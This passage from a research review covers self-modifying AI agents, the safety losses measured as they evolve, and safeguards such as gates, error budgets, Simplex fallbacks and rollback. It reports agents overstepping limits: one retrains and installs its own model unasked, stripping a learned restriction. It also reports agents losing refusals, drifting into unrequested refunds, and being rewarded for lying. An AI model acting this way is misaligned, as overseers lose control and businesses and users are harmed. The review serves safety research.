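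SEAL compares each new program with the current one, not with the best so far, and allows a small drop in score each time, so losses can accumulate. If it allowed a 5% drop per round, ten accepted revisions could reduce the score by about 40%.

### Rewriting an agent in use

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took self-editing beyond benchmarks with *MOSS*, a system built to rewrite the harness of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through services such as Slack and Discord. Other systems for such assistants mostly edit prompts, memories or written skills. Cai and colleagues argue that these edits can't fix a fault in the code that delivers messages or manages sessions.

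MOSS scans recent conversations for poor answers, and users can also flag them. It collects the failures in a batch, and an outside coding agent locates the cause, plans a fix and reviews the plan, then writes the code and reviews it. MOSS builds the new version and runs it on the same tasks in isolated containers. A language model grades the answers on a fixed list of criteria, and the process either repeats or stops. It also stops when several rounds bring no improvement, and MOSS then labels the best version so far "converged", so the label doesn't always mean that the version fixed the failures.

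MOSS doesn't switch to a new version of its code until the user agrees. After the switch, it checks every five seconds that the new version is running and responsive. If the new version passes three checks in a row within 90 seconds, MOSS keeps it. Otherwise, MOSS restores the last version known to work. Conversations, memories and passwords are stored on a separate volume, so they survive in either case.

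These checks would catch a version that crashes but not one that runs normally and gets the customer's name wrong. The consent step also has a weak point, because users normally approve a change by telling the assistant, which then runs the command. The approval therefore passes through the program that is about to change. If an earlier rewrite had damaged how the assistant handles these requests, the user might not notice.

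The published test covers two tasks, each in Chinese and English: checking whether support tickets met their deadlines, and tracing why stock orders are failing. OpenClaw, running on DeepSeek V3.2, had been giving incomplete answers, partly because it bundled several look-ups into one command and the harness muddled the results. MOSS added 177 lines of code that label such results and block the bundled commands. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in one cycle.

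That shows that the loop can find and fix a real fault in a large program, but not that OpenClaw became better in general, because the same four tasks were used to prompt the change and to test it. Only one of the tasks reached the pass mark of 0.75 on average. Blocking a type of command could also break other jobs that depend on it, and the test included no such jobs. Cai and colleagues approved the switch automatically for this run and used benchmark tasks in place of real conversations, so the consent step and the effect on everyday users remain untested.

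### AI that helps to build its successor

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. People sometimes describe this as AI improving itself, but it differs from an agent rewriting its own code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as of August, up from under 1% in February. This work takes place under human supervision.

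By Koch's definition, a company training a new model is not a case of self-modification, because the engineers and their training machinery are outside the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) picks a parent agent, edits it, tests the child and stores it without human approval, but it changes only the code around a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training scripts, which they left out because of the computation required. Training a new model changes far more than the DGM does, but people can still refuse to use the result. There would be less difference between the two if people approved whatever the model proposed.

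Anthropic also notes that its own models made the ratings behind the 26%. These ratings may overstate how much Claude leads, as the Atari programs' own tests overstated how well the programs played. A constant bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change in how the models rate such work might explain part of it.

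## Tests of whether safety behaviour survives self-modification

The experiments in the last section scored agents mainly on how well they did their work, and one agent defeated the only check on honesty. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's safety changes as it improves. They took self-improving systems built by other researchers and gave most of them standard safety tests before and after the changes. They coined the word "misevolution" for the harmful changes they found.

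They treat an agent $\theta$ as four parts: a language model $\mathcal{M}$, a memory, a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ and a workflow $\mathcal{W}$, which is the sequence of steps the agent goes through. After each task, an update function $f$ may change any of these parts:

$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r), \qquad \theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did and $r$ is the feedback it received. Designers usually choose $f$ to maximise total performance over many tasks. Unless they add a safety term, the agent can stop refusing requests it used to refuse without lowering this total.

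### Training on self-made exercises

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which one model both sets coding problems and solves them, while a Python program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen family before and after this training. One of the tests, HarmBench, has 400 harmful requests, and a separate classifier judges whether each answer is safe. All four models became less safe, as did a larger model that had trained on planning tasks it had created.

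The researchers repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two of the smaller models and ran HarmBench every ten steps to see how the loss of safety develops. The share of safe answers fell gradually over 200 steps. This fits the trilemma's claim that isolated, self-evolving agents lose their safety, though 200 steps can't show that the decline is inevitable.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, plans its own training tasks based on its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

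The loss of safety occurred even when the self-made exercises contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model's safety training is shallow and wears away easily. Absolute-Zero rewards correct code but not refusals, so refusals could weaken as a side effect. Ordinary training on harmless data can have the same effect, so a useful control would train the same models for as many steps on exercises written by people. If they lost as much safety, the cause would be further training in general, not self-directed training in particular. Some of the Qwen models were "base" versions, which hadn't been through the usual final training in following instructions and declining harmful ones, so they had less safety training to lose than a finished assistant.

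Models may soon be able to change their weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, and nobody appears to have replicated the result. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way, but that person can't tell from a maths score whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse.

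### A memory that weakened refusals

Refusals fell most in SE-Agent, a bug-fixing agent that keeps notes on strategies that worked but whose weights never changed. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, and let it evolve for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious programs from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, first without the notes and then with them in the prompt. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

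| Outcome | Without memory | With accumulated memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 159 (99.4%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| Attack succeeded | 1 (0.6%) | 33 (20.6%) |
| Neither | 0 | 40 (25.0%) |

The 40 answers in the last row counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. The judge's scale also includes irrelevant code and incomplete programs.

The agent did accumulate these notes, but the two prompts differed in more than what it had learned. Both described the model as a helpful coding assistant, but the prompt with memory also contained text about earlier software jobs and an invitation to use that text to "help you complete the current task". Either addition could have weakened refusals by itself, since a model that has just read about a series of bug fixes may treat the next request as one more job. Two further runs would help separate the causes: one with ordinary software documentation of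 equal length in place of the notes, and one with the notes but no invitation to use them.

The wording seems to matter. When the researchers told the model that the memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself, refusals rose from 87 to 107.

Even if extra text caused the loss, it matters just as much to someone running the agent, because an agent with a memory always carries extra text. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the problem is length, a shorter memory would help, but if particular notes caused the loss, someone has to find and remove them. All 160 requests tested notes from the same evolution run, so the loss in another run of the same agent might be much smaller, or larger.

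Deleting an agent's notes would restore its original prompt and, presumably, its original refusals. Retraining is harder to undo unless someone kept the old weights. People can also read the notes, but to judge a change in weights they must rely almost entirely on testing how the model behaves.

But reading the notes isn't enough to predict behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes how a model, while summarising its progress on a coding task, added an unrelated instruction that described itself as free of an assistant's obligations. OpenAI saw no difference in what the model did next. SE-Agent's text came from ordinary software jobs, yet nearly half the refusals disappeared.

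### The agent that offered refunds

An agent can also learn a bad habit from its memory. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that finds refunds in its records alongside high ratings, and starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for them.

Most of the researchers' evidence for this kind of failure comes from memories they wrote by hand. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each of which showed the agent six past episodes, three successes and three failures, and then a new request. In one service case, the request was only a question about the exchange policy. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the past episodes against the interests of the customer or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro merely reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and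 suggested deep breathing.

These tests measure how a model responds to a misleading record, not how often an agent would build such a record. The prompts also push the agent towards the mistake. The service prompt, for example, calls the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000", defines success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and includes the past success rate of each action.

Agents without memories were scored as making no unsafe decisions. The comparison with them may be weaker than it looks, because under the published instructions, the AI judge decides whether memory led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If the judge applied the same test to agents without memories, a score of zero was almost guaranteed. A person also judged the answers, which would make the comparison more reliable if that person looked for any bad decision, whether or not memory caused it.

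In a smaller test, the agent started with an empty memory. In each round, a simulated customer described a problem or asked about a policy, the agent chose an action and replied, and a simulated evaluator's score was added to the agent's memory. Both the customer and the agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B. After every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that, a few rounds earlier, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and that it came to prefer refunds whatever the customer had said.

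This is better evidence of drift, but it comes from one run of 100 rounds, and there were only ten test requests, so one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. The instructions also forbade the simulated customer to ask for a refund in its opening line, so an unrequested refund wasn't always a mistake. It may well be right for a customer who reports a torn book, though not for one who asks how long the warranty lasts.

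The evaluator instructions that Shao and colleagues publish with this experiment are for a sales scenario in which a customer wants a drone to do something it can't. The evaluator must give a high score only if the sales agent lies about what the drone can do. An agent that learns from these scores is rewarded for lying, so a test of this kind can show whether it resists a bad incentive, but doesn't estimate what the agent would learn from ordinary customers.

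### Insecure tools

Some agents write small programs and save them as tools for later jobs. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks, each pair aimed at a different type of security weakness. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive, and the agent might write a tool to do it. The second task was similar, but the archive might contain a file path designed to point outside the chosen folder.

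On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The rates ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, a difference of only five cases. The 65.5% consists of 34.5% in which the tool itself had a weakness and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

Unlike the tests of refusals, this one has no baseline from before the agent began making and keeping tools. The result shows that self-made tools are often unsafe, but it doesn't show that making and keeping them made the agent's code less secure, because an agent that wrote new code for every job might do just as badly. Reuse also adds risk, because any flaw recurs each time the agent uses the tool, and a tool that suits one job may be wrong for another. In an example that the researchers wrote by hand, an agent made a tool to find personal details in customer data,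 using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could help identify patients.

Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and had six models turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 27 samples (7.3%), and two models refused just one. This tests resistance to attack, since the code was planted deliberately. An agent that used only projects without malicious code would not face this problem, though it might still collect badly written tools.

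### A workflow that selected against refusals

AFlow is a program that searches for a better arrangement of an agent's steps. Shao and colleagues started it with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B writes an answer, and let it try variants for 20 rounds on a set of programming problems. The best workflow it found generates three separate answers, then combines them or chooses between them.

On the 160 malicious requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing about this design looks dangerous. The researchers traced the change to the choosing step, which can favour a more detailed answer over a safer one. For one request, it selected a program that contained working malicious communication over one that only printed messages.

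A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each of the three attempts refuses with a probability of 0.363, independently of the others, and the choosing step accepts a refusal only when all three refuse. The workflow would then refuse with probability

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or about 5% of the time, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. However, they ran the model at a setting that makes its answers to the same request very similar. The three attempts would then tend to refuse together, and choosing between them would remove fewer refusals than this. Some other change in the workflow, perhaps in the instructions for each step, may have contributed.

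AFlow scored its variants only on programming problems that an agent should solve. To score refusals too, the designers would have had to include requests that the agent should refuse.

### How much the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. They gave the retrained model a short round of safety training. For the other routes, they added a few words to a prompt, such as an instruction to consider safety when combining answers.

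| System | Measure | Before | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero, 7B base model | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| SE-Agent, accumulated memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Hand-written memories, average | Unsafe decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| AFlow workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of these systems returned to its starting level. SE-Agent had lost 72 refusals and regained 20, while the AFlow workflow had lost 49 and regained 12.

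The remedy for malicious projects looks much better. Telling Qwen3-235B to assess each project and refuse any that seemed unsafe raised its refusal rate from 7.3% to 69%, though about three in ten still got through. The instruction may also make an agent refuse safe projects, so a fair assessment needs the refusal rate on clean code too. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest an automatic security scan and a second check whenever the agent reuses a tool, but they didn't test either. They also recommend gates and rollback, which other researchers have tried.

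AI companies have since released stronger models than the ones tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. General ability also predicted safety poorly within the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled by hand-written memories, yet it had the lowest rate of unsafe tool use. GPT-5 was the least easily misled by the memories, which suggests that better training can help. The memory problem may still outlast these models, because newer models often continued an inherited drift in the goal-drift experiments.

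### Does harmless use cause drift?

If an agent misbehaves after an attacker plants a false memory, the test proves that the attack is possible. One successful path can establish an attack, as Chen and colleagues point out in their survey, which draws on 683 papers up to October 2026. But because the attacker chooses a memory that works, the result doesn't show how often an agent would go wrong over months of ordinary jobs, when nobody is choosing its memories for their effect.

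Drift occurs in tests even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues cite work in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, both on the web and in embodied settings. They explain how this can happen by tracing how the role of a piece of stored information changes. The service agent, for example, might first store an accurate, harmless note that a customer received a refund and gave a high rating. It then generalises the note into a rule that refunds please customers, and starts using the rule to decide how to spend the company's money. The agent had permission to store the note but not to set refund policy with it. Chen and colleagues call the missing permission "activation authority", the right of stored information to influence a later decision.

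The same example shows why the harm may be hard to undo. Deleting the original note leaves the rule in place, and even if the rule is deleted too, the agent could relearn it from later notes about refunds it gave because of the rule. A test that ends when the agent refuses the next refund would miss this. Chen and colleagues therefore want experiments that follow an agent over many updates, trace the harm to the update that caused it, remove that update's influence, and then let the agent keep learning to see whether the harm returns. The work they reviewed contains little evidence about that last stage.

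To estimate how often harmless use leads to drift, researchers would also need many separate agents. They could give each one a series of ordinary jobs and repeat a fixed set of safety tests at intervals, without letting the agent store anything from the tests. A matching group would do the same jobs with learning turned off, and another would have an equal amount of unrelated text in its prompt. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of learning from that of a longer prompt, which Shao and colleagues' test of SE-Agent could not do.

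The number of agents matters because drift may be rare and sudden, as it was for the service agent at round 60. If 20 agents finished the trial and none drifted, the true rate of drift could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 agents with no drift. Shao and colleagues' 100-round simulation followed one agent.

### An agent that replaced its own model

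In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular reported that an agent had changed its own model without being asked. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system built on a single open-weights model, one that an organisation can download, run and alter. One copy of the model powered an application that translated plain-language requests into a made-up database language called kelp, and another powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

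The application got every kelp query wrong in an initial test. The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries. They didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and installed the result. The new model then powered both the application and all future copies of the agent.

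This counts as self-modification by Koch's definition, because the agent started the training and installed the result itself. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models sometimes proposed training even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

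The new model could bring unwanted changes. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the researchers planted six pieces of invented private information in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including a home address. In another test, the researchers taught the shared model not to answer questions about certain fictional companies, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, and the restriction disappeared from every service that used the model.

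These tests show that an ordinary request can lead to an unauthorised change of model and that a learned restriction may not survive it. Because Irregular staged them, they can't show how often this happens in real organisations, many of which would not give a coding agent access to both the weights and the live service. The restriction was harmless, and the complaint in the agent's instructions was about refusals. The agent could reasonably have read the request as a reason to remove the restriction, so the test is not evidence that it wanted to escape a safety rule.

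But a real safety rule could disappear in the same way. Users who complain about too many refusals seldom know which ones the designers intended, and neither does an agent working only from their complaints. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may change the model and on how people test and approve the result. Whoever approves it would need a list of the intended refusals, with a test for each, because the agent's own tests may cover only the complaint it set out to fix.

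## Experiments on safeguards for self-modification

The coding agent in Irregular's test could remove a restriction because it had permission to retrain the model and install the result. A designer could have limited what the agent may change, tested each change before it took effect, monitored the system afterwards, undone the change, or stopped the system. The first two safeguards can prevent harm, but they rely on predicting how a change will behave. The others can respond to its actual effects, though some harm may already have occurred by then.

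### Limits on authority

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends giving a self-modifying agent only the permissions it needs, for a limited time, and keeping capability separate from authority. For example, an agent may write a tool that issues refunds, but the payment system should block the tool until somebody authorises it.

Such limits are harder to keep when agents can copy or replace themselves. Suppose an owner lets an agent spend $100 a day. If the agent splits into two copies that both inherit the limit, together they can spend $200 a day. Restoring an old version can also restore old permissions. If the owner withdrew the agent's access to customer records on Tuesday and then restored Monday's version, the agent might regain that access. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) sets out 32 test cases for violations like these, and a system must get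 all of them right. The tests also measure how many safe successors the system allows, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### The Simplex architecture

A robot that is allowed to drive can still drive somewhere it can't get back from. Control engineers handle this with the Simplex architecture. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes it as three programs. A complex controller does the job and may contain errors. A formally verified safety controller is the fallback. A decision module selects which of the two controls the system.

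A state is admissible if it breaks no safety condition. It is recoverable if the fallback could take over there and keep the machine in admissible states from then on. The recoverable set can be smaller than the viability kernel, because a state belongs to the kernel if some course of action would work, while Simplex relies on one particular fallback.

In one version, the decision module checks whether running the complex controller for one more interval, and then the fallback, could lead to an inadmissible state. If so, the fallback takes over immediately. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes another common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by the farthest the state could move in one time step. The fallback takes over when the machine leaves the smaller set.

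Suppose the rover's fallback drives straight home at 1 unit of charge per step, so it can recover the rover from any state with $c \ge d + 1$. At distance 3 with 6 units, the planner proposes a step outwards. This would leave 5 units at distance 4, which is just enough, so the decision module allows it. If the rover started with 5 units, the same step would leave 4, one too few, so the fallback would drive it home instead.

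As with a barrier filter, this protection holds no matter how the rover rewrites its planner. In aircraft, the fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, applied Simplex to mobile robots that follow a path. It maintained safety when the researchers introduced faults, and also when the main controller was a learned one that nobody had certified. In Simplex, a weak fallback restricts the main controller. If the rover's fallback used 2 units per step, it would need 7 units at distance 3, although a better driver could get home with 4. To reduce this restriction, Jäger and colleagues provide several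 fallbacks and work out, while the robot is running, which states are safe in the current context.

A fallback is difficult to verify in advance, especially if it is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace that verification. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. This suggests that even the fallback could modify itself, provided the checks stay fixed.

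Simplex enforces only the limits that its designers expressed as states of the machine. A rewritten planner could repeatedly drive the rover to the edge of the recoverable set, where the fallback would take over and bring it home, without ever inspecting a pipe. For an assistant that starts giving unrequested refunds, nobody has defined a recoverable set or verified a fallback. Abdi and colleagues add that the original design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes the fallback or the decision module, Simplex no longer protects the machine. A self-modifying planner might cause this by accident, for instance by using up the memory that the other two programs need.

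### A budget for mistakes

Any admission gate can pass a bad change. If each of 100 harmful proposals has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A system that modifies itself every night would reach 100 proposals in little more than three months.

An error budget sets a limit $\alpha$ on the chance of ever accepting a bad change, and divides it among the tests. One way is to allow proposal number $k$ an error probability of

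$$\alpha_k = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, these shares never add up to more than $\alpha$, however many proposals there are. With a 5% budget, the first proposal gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The errors don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. But each test must keep its stated error rate given everything that happened before it. A system that tuned its proposal to the test questions would break this condition.

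In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use such budgets to replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical evidence. Their system accepts a new version only if fresh tests show that it scores higher than the current one. The system must reserve part of the budget for each proposal before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted attempts also count against the budget, so the agent can't get a new one by restarting the program. The agent also can't change the evaluator, its access to the test data or the record of spending.

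The system can check results as they arrive. This would normally raise the error rate, because the system could keep checking until the new version looked better by chance. Wu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running score. Suppose the score starts at 1, rises by 25% whenever only the new version solves a task, and falls by 25% whenever only the old version does. If the new version is no better, the score's expected value doesn't grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. With a 5% error budget, the first proposal needs a score of about 33, which takes 16 wins without a loss. The tenth needs about 3,290, which takes 37.

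In the main experiment, the system adjusted a numerical integration program, scored by the share of 36 problems it solved accurately enough. Each acceptance rule was tested in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. An acceptance counted as bad if the change didn't improve the score.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a bad acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening on eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
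| Screening, then a test with a 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test from a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The second test, rather than the budget, produced nearly all the benefit. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers from the program, even quick screening made no mistakes. In further simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs in which the system wrongly accepted a change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented involved changes with no effect, and it also made the system reject some useful changes. In one setting, the system accepted 5.0 improvements per run with the budget and 5.4 without it.

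These experiments didn't include a long series of bad proposals, the case where a budget is most useful. If all 40 proposals were bad and each had the full 5% chance of passing, a gate without a budget would let at least one through 87% of the time. When most proposals are good, a budget prevents some progress.

Wu and colleagues also tried the budgeted gate on a program that learns to classify images. The gate accepted a proposal that improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The next proposal scored 0.4 points higher on the images used to select it but showed no improvement in the fresh test, so the gate kept the existing version.

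The budget covers only the score the designers declared. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise defines reliable adoption as an increase in expected reward on users' tasks. By either standard, accepting a change that raises the score is correct even if the change also removes half of an agent's refusals.

Refusals would need a separate test with its own error budget. Suppose the gate must establish that a new version complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. With a 5% error budget, the first proposed version would have to refuse 348 randomly chosen harmful requests without a failure, and the tenth would have to refuse 806.

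### Certificates for a coding agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a coding agent with a built-in error budget. "Anytime-valid" means that a statistical guarantee holds however often the system checks its results. The underlying language model is frozen, but two other parts can change. One is a small adapter that chooses among short strategy instructions such as "smallest diff", and the other is the harness, including its prompt, tools, memory and step limits. A separate controller decides whether to keep each change and issues a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget it used.

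To judge an edit to the harness, the controller runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It accepts the edit if

$$L - \varepsilon W \ge -\tau$$

Here $L$ is an anytime-valid lower bound on the average gain in reward, $W$ measures how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards, $\varepsilon$ sets the weight given to that shift, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. If $\tau$ is above zero, the controller may accept small losses that add up, as could happen with SEAL.

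SEA's certificate rests on statistical methods that are each sound under their own assumptions, but Sengupta leaves the safety of the whole system as a conjecture. The agent writes the edits that the gate evaluates, and each accepted edit changes the conditions for evaluating the next. The correction for this depends on $\varepsilon$, which designers must choose because there is no guaranteed way to estimate it while the system runs. Sengupta also found that one obvious formula for dividing a budget would have allocated 1.69 times the total.

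The SEA experiments used 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 solved 28 without SEA, 29 with SEA's scaffolding but none of its algorithms, and 34 with the full set of algorithms. GLM 5.2 solved 24 with the scaffolding alone and 28 with the full set. However, the "full set" left out the gate for harness edits, because a round with that gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the other controllers combined.

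In a separate run with only that gate switched on, the gate accepted no edits, yet GPT-5.5 solved 36 problems, more than with the full set. Sengupta attributes this to chance, since without any edits the agent was in the same configuration that had solved 29. If so, chance produced a difference of 7 problems, larger than the gain of 5 he credits to the algorithms. Each configuration ran only once, so the experiment can't show how much the algorithms helped. It also provides no evidence about how the gate performs when it accepts edits.

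A simpler gate in SEA did catch a wrong diagnosis. About half of the edits proposed by a group of models failed to apply, and a plausible cause was the plus and minus signs that the models had copied from a list of changes. Removing the signs from 34 failed edits repaired none of them, so the system rejected the fix. Most of the edits had failed because they referred to code that an earlier patch had already replaced.

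### Watching changes add up

A series of changes can remove a safeguard even if each one looks minor. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this progressive envelope degradation. In its example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write data, and then disables the approval step that governed the tool. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss the overall effect. Comparing the latest version with the last one that people fully reviewed would reveal it.

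Some changes are dangerous only in combination. Suppose an agent stores the address of an outside server in its memory, learns to back up its files before every job, and acquires a tool for uploading them. Each change may be harmless alone, but together they could lead the agent to send customer records to a stranger. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) proposes tracing how every accepted update affects memory, instructions and tools, because treating an update as one unit can hide such interactions.

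*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the agent after every turn. If the agent stalls or starts doing worse, the monitor reports the problem and the agent writes a new rule for itself. The rule stays provisional until it has worked on recorded cases or in a forward trial without making anything else worse. The agent can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the recorded cases or the list of approved rules. This process is much more thorough than MOSS's check, which confirms only that a new version is running and responsive, but it can still miss harm that the evaluator doesn't measure.

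### Useful changes that could not be undone

Monitoring helps most if the system can reverse a change that turns out badly. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could write both changes to an agent harness and instructions for undoing them. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had one attempt at each of 600 tasks, such as changing a setting, registering a tool or adding a filter that processes every request.

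Reversing a change requires information about the state before it. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new state contains only the 60, so the agent must save the 30 first. If there was no time limit before, undoing the change means deleting the setting. EvoUndo therefore applied and reversed each change from many starting states and checked whether the original state returned. A change had to pass on all ten development states, then on at least 19 of 20 similar hidden states and at least 19 of 20 with a different structure.

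Of the 600 changes, 122 didn't achieve their purpose, 281 achieved it and passed the recovery tests, and 197 achieved it but failed those tests. So about 41% of the changes that achieved their purpose couldn't be reliably undone. The failure rate depended heavily on what the model changed. None of the 100 changes to settings failed the recovery tests, but 75 of the 100 changes to the sequence of filters did.

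Sah and colleagues first tried conventional repair. They told the model how its undo program had failed and let it try again, up to four times. Feedback that identified the type of fault had fixed 114 of 120 undo programs that they had broken on purpose, but none of the four kinds of feedback fixed any of the 197 natural failures. Asking for a fresh attempt with no feedback fixed six.

The main obstacle was the language in which the model had to write the undo program. The language had commands to save and restore settings, prompts, tools and routing, but none for filter order, files or network connections. A fixed procedure with access to each change and the true starting state found a working undo program for only 48 of the 197 changes. When the researchers added commands to record and restore the missing kinds of state, the same procedure could undo 191.

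The model received both languages and two levels of feedback. Brief feedback identified the part of the harness that had not returned to its original state, and detailed feedback also listed the exact differences.

| Feedback and language | All 197 failures | The 48 recoverable in the basic language | The 143 that needed the richer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, basic language | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, basic language | 38 | 38 | 0 |
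| Brief, richer language | 180 | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed, richer language | 167 | 34 | 133 |

The number of useful changes that passed the recovery tests rose from 281 to 461 with brief feedback and the richer language. The model could revise only the undo program and the record that program relied on, so it couldn't pass the tests by weakening the original change.

However, the result depended on the model. On a subset of 96 failures, the same combination rescued 85 with gpt-oss-120b but only 53 with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Detailed feedback slightly helped Qwen in the richer language, whereas it had made gpt-oss-120b worse.

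Stricter testing let through fewer faulty undo programs but also rejected some good ones. In a trial on 300 new tasks, 179 undo programs passed when the researchers tested them from two starting states, but 30 of these failed a larger hidden test. With 20 starting states, 105 passed and none of these failed the hidden test, but the stricter test also rejected 47 programs that would have passed the hidden one.

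An ordinary backup of only the values that a change had affected did better than EvoUndo in a direct comparison. The researchers made one change to the harness, then a second that they wanted to keep, and tried to undo only the first. When the two changes touched different parts of the harness, the selective backup succeeded in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When both touched the same part, the selective backup succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the selective backup failed. Restoring the whole harness never worked, because it erased the second change too. EvoUndo may still help where a system can't save and restore values directly, but the experiment didn't test that.

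All these tests concern the state of the harness, but a change may also affect the world outside it. An agent that increases the number of times it retries a payment can later restore the old number, but doing so doesn't return money it has sent twice. Sah and colleagues leave outside systems out of their model and note that irreversible effects require compensation. A refund can compensate a customer for a duplicate payment, but nothing comparable exists for confidential data that a stranger has read.

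For this reason, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends authorisation and physical or spending limits for actions with serious consequences. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent issue 200 unjustified refunds of $40 a day, and nobody notices for three days. The company loses $24,000, and restoring the old version doesn't recover the money. A limit of $1,000 a day on refunds would have kept the loss to $3,000, even though the limit doesn't detect the fault.

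### Permission to keep running

NASA researchers developed a method that makes a system stop by default, whereas most stop buttons work only if somebody presses them and the machine obeys. The method is based on apoptosis, the process by which a cell in the body destroys itself. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs (2018), a managing program generates "stay-alive" signals based on how well the system is functioning and what state it is in. Depending on the signal, the system keeps running, goes to sleep or destroys itself. NASA proposed the method for networks of sensors, computers and spacecraft. In a related version, a visiting software agent must present valid credentials or it may self-destruct.

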